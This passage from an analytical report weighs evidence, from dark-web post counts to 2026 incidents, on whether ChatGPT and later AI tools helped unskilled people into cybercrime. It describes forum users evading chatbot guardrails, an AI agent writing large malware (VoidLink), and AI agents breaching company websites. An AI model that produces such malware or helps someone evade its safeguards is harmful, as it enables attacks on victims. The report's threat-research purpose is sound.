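| Recorded Future | About 1,582 references to threat actors "discussing and sharing" code from ChatGPT | Not stated; at most the eight weeks from ChatGPT's launch to the report | Dark-web and special-access sources, with no full list |
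| Sophos | Fewer than 100 posts about AI on two forums | Not stated | Two of the four forums it studied, which it did not identify |
| Kaspersky | Nearly 3,000 posts about illegal uses of ChatGPT and similar models | 2023 | The dark web, with no list of sites |

Recorded Future found about 28 references a day, while Kaspersky's figure comes to only about eight posts a day. The difference must come at least partly from what the companies counted and where they looked, not just from a sharp fall in interest after January 2023, because Kaspersky counted a broader subject and found that discussion peaked in March. One post can contain several references, and a company that monitors more forums will find more posts even if interest is the same.

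Kaspersky counted another 3,000 posts advertising ChatGPT accounts, and noted that sellers had published some of them repeatedly. Including these posts would double its total but add no evidence of malware or phishing.

Growth rates have a similar weakness, because a subject can grow very quickly from a low base and still make up a small share of discussion. The Independent reported an analysis by NordVPN, which sells privacy software, that found new dark-web posts about ChatGPT increased sevenfold between January and February 2023. NordVPN called the exploitation of ChatGPT "the dark web's hottest topic", almost the opposite of what Sophos found, but both could be right about their own data.

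Headlines tended to omit these distinctions. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Cybercrime Discussions Spike to Nearly 3K Posts on Dark Web* (2024) presented Kaspersky's full-year total as a spike. It also left out Kaspersky analyst Alisa Kulishenko's view that criminals' experiments were helping to lower the barrier to entry but were unlikely to revolutionise attacks in 2024.

Of the three companies in the table, only Sophos compared AI with another subject on the same forums, cryptocurrency. This gives some idea of how much attention AI received, but many subjects would look minor beside cryptocurrency, because criminals use it for payments and steal it. A comparison with posts about phishing kits or ready-made malware would have been more useful for judging whether script kiddies were turning to ChatGPT instead.

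## Whether unskilled offenders gained: the evidence to 2026

By 2026, researchers had three more years of forum posts to read, and an AI company had published figures on people it had banned for hacking. Researchers still disagreed about whether AI had lowered the barrier to entry. They differed on what beginners lack and on whether the people who benefit from AI ever post on forums.

### Whether programming skill was the barrier

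The largest study of the question, by Hughes and colleagues, suggests that an inability to program was mostly not holding would-be criminals back, although Insikt Group had assumed that it was holding back many of them. Hughes and colleagues did a keyword search of a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads, started between November 2022 and December 2025, that might concern AI. They used software to sort the threads by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 closely.

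They found that beginners had gained little, mainly because ready-made tools already existed. Since the 2000s, criminals have increasingly sold each other finished services, such as access to hacked networks or the use of infected computers, along with help in using them. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters only marginally, and that success depends more on organisation, administration and getting the money out.

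Recorded Future's own figures support this. In *2026 State of Security* (2026), its Insikt Group counted 289 new ransomware variants in 2025, a third more than the year before. Most came from leaked source code and from builders, programs that assemble a new version of existing ransomware. The group also noted that infostealer kits for sale or rent let lower-skilled criminals carry out attacks. Criminals can use leaked code, builders and these kits without a chatbot.

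The beginners who did try to write criminal tools with AI often got stuck, as in Sophos's 2023 study. Forum members warned that someone without basic programming knowledge would not know how to ask the chatbot for a fix. Most people who reported success could already program, and many were describing their day jobs or legal hobby projects. They used a chatbot instead of searching the web for error messages. This evidence counts against Insikt Group's argument, which relied on ChatGPT's ability to explain and correct its code.

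Hughes and colleagues also doubt that beginners want a chatbot as a teacher, because newcomers value the company and identity they get from a forum as much as the knowledge. Singapore's CSA had expected novices to use ChatGPT mainly to learn, and to leave the forums as they did. Novices who left would no longer be seen on the forums, so both could be right.

Guardrails were another obstacle. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. So beginners' poor results partly reflect what AI companies allowed, and beginners might have done better with an equally capable model that refused nothing.

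AI changed fraud, spam and routine work more. People used it to fill websites with articles that earned advertising money, run social media bots, write e-books and keep romance scams going. One user who sold faked romantic content said he could reply to messages in a cloned voice. Insikt Group had found early signs of this in money-making tutorials in early 2023. But these schemes still took a lot of manual work, many brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

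Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, reading another 575 threads. From January, forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude on a large scale for programming, mostly to write ordinary software for illegal businesses. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. AI had apparently solved this last group's programming problem, but other obstacles to making money remained.

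The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and private conversations. Its sorting software also left many threads unclassified, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI. The missing classifications weaken the study's figures on trends more than its account of beginners, which comes from close reading. But that account has the same bias as Sophos's 2023 study, because people who succeed may not post about it.

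Hughes and colleagues reply that if beginners were making real gains, someone would be selling guides and tools to other beginners, as forum members do with most things that work. This is a good argument against a large change but a weaker one against a small change, because nobody would pay for a guide that saves a few evenings of work.

### USDoD before and after ChatGPT

USDoD's history shows that a serious criminal may need little programming skill. Reports in early 2023 described him as a first-time scripter who had finished an encryption program with ChatGPT's help. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024), he had also used the name NetSec. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's launch, NetSec offered email addresses and passwords for 659 members of Brazil's Federal Police on another forum.

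By the time USDoD posted the encryption script in December 2022, he had also broken into InfraGard, an FBI programme for sharing information with private companies. He applied for membership in the name of the chief executive of a major American financial company. The FBI approved the application a few weeks later, apparently without reaching the real executive to check. USDoD said he then used "a simple program" to collect the contact details of more than 80,000 members. KrebsOnSecurity reported the breach the same month he posted the script.

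The impersonation was the hard part. USDoD could have got the simple program from someone else, so his using it does not contradict his statement that the encryption script was the first he had written.

He later committed bigger crimes. He admitted to KrebsOnSecurity that he had stolen data from National Public Data, an American background-check company, in 2024, though he denied leaking or selling it. In August 2024 he posted code for attacking websites and said he had written it himself. If that is true, he had become a much better programmer in 20 months, and a chatbot may have helped him. But neither KrebsOnSecurity nor Recorded Future's own news service, The Record, links his later crimes to ChatGPT.

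In October 2024, Brazilian police arrested a man in Belo Horizonte who is alleged to be USDoD. The Record's *Hacker allegedly behind attacks on FBI, Airbus, National Public Data arrested* reports that the police did not name him but said he had boasted of disclosing the InfraGard data. They also suspected him of selling Federal Police data in May 2020 and February 2022. If he is USDoD and made the May 2020 sale, USDoD was committing crimes at least two and a half years before ChatGPT's release.

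USDoD is therefore a poor example of someone whom ChatGPT helped to enter cybercrime. But his case does not show that ChatGPT was useless to him, or how useful it would be to people with no criminal experience.

### What open forums miss

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) argues that the people who get the most out of AI stay away from forums, which would make forum studies less informative. Check Point found that most forum users ask a model for malware as if they were typing into a search engine, and get unsophisticated results. People who combine security knowledge with disciplined use of AI leave far fewer traces.

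Its example is VoidLink, a collection of malware for Linux computers with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. Check Point first thought a coordinated team had spent months on it. Then the developer accidentally exposed planning documents, which showed that one person had built it with a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance. The developer set out the project's goals and limits and had an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) turn them into a detailed plan. The agent then wrote and tested the code in stages while the developer reviewed it, producing more than 88,000 lines in less than a week. Check Point estimated that the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks.

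VoidLink is good evidence that forum research can miss important uses of AI, since even specialists examining the malware did not realise that AI had written it. Check Point goes further and recommends assuming by default that AI was involved in malware. One case is a weak basis for that assumption, which is also hard to test if the code doesn't show whether AI was used.

VoidLink does not support the claim about beginners, though, because its developer had deep security knowledge. AI let that one person do the work of a team, which fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that programming assistants mainly help people who are already skilled. Check Point called VoidLink ready for deployment, but that does not show it was used in an attack.

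Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a study of forum posts from the first months of 2026, likewise allows that some threat actors may be testing AI quietly. On the forums, Sophos found curiosity, scepticism and many claims it had not verified. One forum administrator announced a program for disguising malware and said AI had helped improve it. The announcement used almost the same words as another person's post on X the day before.

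Sophos also noticed more offers since January to hire or partner with people who could use AI on someone else's behalf. Hughes and colleagues would expect something like this trade in AI services if AI were useful to criminals, and they also saw growing demand for AI skills in 2026. But someone who hires a specialist has paid to get around the skill barrier, much as script kiddies do when they buy finished malware.

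Sophos reported that some forum members feared AI would take work away from people who write malware for others. If their customers were now writing their own malware with a chatbot, that would be strong evidence for Insikt Group's claim, but Sophos gave no sales figures. Hughes and colleagues found forum users complaining of falling prices and disappearing freelance work in 2026, though the complaints were about software services in general.

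### Recorded Future's later assessments

AI models improved greatly after January 2023, but Recorded Future still made restrained claims about their use in attacks. In its February 2026 review, it said that 2025 was "not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations". It based this judgment on its AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3), a five-level scale of how far attackers have built AI into their malware and operations. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* defines the levels and sorts known cases into them.

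| AIM3 level | What attackers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes and proofs of concept | PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to come from an academic project |
| 2. Adopting | Use AI for familiar jobs such as writing phishing emails and code | A tool for controlling infected computers that a state-sponsored group developed with Google's Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | Have malware or attack tools consult a model while they run | Lamehug, an infostealer that asks an online model for commands |
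| 4. Transforming | Let AI plan and carry out many steps under human supervision | A Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, the only case and a disputed one |
| 5. Scaling | Run whole campaigns without human oversight | None verified |

In September, Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) placed most AI malware from the first half of the year at Levels 1 to 3. Attackers were using AI to improve existing methods rather than to run attacks autonomously.

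But AIM3 does not measure how skilled the attacker is. A beginner who got a chatbot to write a working infostealer would only be at Level 2, even if he could never have written one himself. Low scores are therefore good evidence against malware that acts on its own, but weak evidence about whether AI has let more people into cybercrime.

Recorded Future never withdrew its original claim. The February review says that AI lowered barriers to entry for both governments and criminals, and that its use in malware development "meaningfully expands what lower-skilled threat actors can achieve". But it does not estimate how many lower-skilled actors there are, or compare what they can do with and without AI. It also says that people could get everything three new criminal chatbots offered by evading the guardrails on ordinary models.

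The September report is more specific about skilled attackers. Insikt Group expects AI to make it cheaper for them to develop exploits, which are programs that use flaws in other software. It counted 215 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026, up from 161 a year earlier, but such an increase can have many causes.

AI models' abilities in tests have changed much faster than the criminal activity Recorded Future has observed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in one version of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 after tests with an earlier Claude model. Recorded Future also said that a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed that AI agents could find a flaw and turn it into an attack with little human help. The source for this claim is an OpenAI notice about a security incident during a model evaluation,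 so it is evidence of AI's abilities, not of how beginners are using them.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar gap in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It collected 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, but only 12 had turned up on the customer computers it monitors. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, security tests or samples that researchers had submitted. The true number of attacks with AI-written malware could be much higher, because VoidLink shows that such code need not look different from human-written malware.

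### Anthropic's review of banned accounts

Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, whether or not they post on forums. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI for preparations such as writing malware, and only 54 (6.5%) for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a hacked network.

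Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The company concluded that less sophisticated people could now have AI do work inside a network that had once required technical knowledge. This finding is the strongest recent support for Insikt Group's claim, and it concerns much more serious crime than the simple scripts of 2023.

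In the fuller report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain that they selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample even of those that Anthropic banned. The score adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It does not predict whether an attack would succeed, and a user can score highly without a known victim. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

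Anthropic says that more low- and mid-skill users asked for help with live operations in the second half of the year, but it does not say how many. It calls the overall change in techniques subtle. The least skilled users tried about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which Anthropic takes as a sign that AI has narrowed the gap between them. But these averages count the techniques people tried with the model and don't measure how well the results worked.

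Anthropic's findings and those of Hughes and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic looked only at people it had caught doing something malicious, so malware was bound to feature heavily, while Hughes and colleagues looked at a broad population of forum users, most of whom wanted easy money. A small number of unskilled people could be getting a great deal of help from AI even if most script kiddies get very little. Neither study can show what the same people would have managed without AI.

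### Novices in a test and in the news

A controlled study can answer that last question, at least for the tasks it includes. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) describes a test on 30 first-year university students with no experience of phishing or web development. One group did a set of phishing tasks with AI and the other with only the internet. The AI group completed five times as many tasks and spent 57% less time on them.

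This is direct evidence that AI can help complete beginners with phishing, the use for which *I, Chatbot* made its most convincing case. But the sample of thirty people was small, the students worked under supervision, and nothing they made reached a real victim. Criminals can also rent phishing services, so the ordinary internet may not be the right comparison.

News reports from 2026 describe people who used AI in real attacks. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026), published in June, describes the case closest to the offender Insikt Group had in mind, and the harm is far greater than in any of Insikt Group's 2023 examples. How much the case supports Insikt Group's claim depends on what "amateur" means, because someone who has hacked as a hobby for years can be skilled.

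In July, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reported on a boy in Japan who allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks. The attack disrupted the company's services and deleted 46,812 accounts, and he faces charges of business obstruction. His age does not show that he was a beginner, since some teenagers are capable programmers. The case would be strong evidence that ChatGPT helped an unskilled offender if investigators established that he could not have written the software himself.

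The largest of these cases is also the least likely to involve a beginner. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (October 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, at a cost of $50 according to the headline. Almost anyone could afford that, but some people would not know how to direct the agents.
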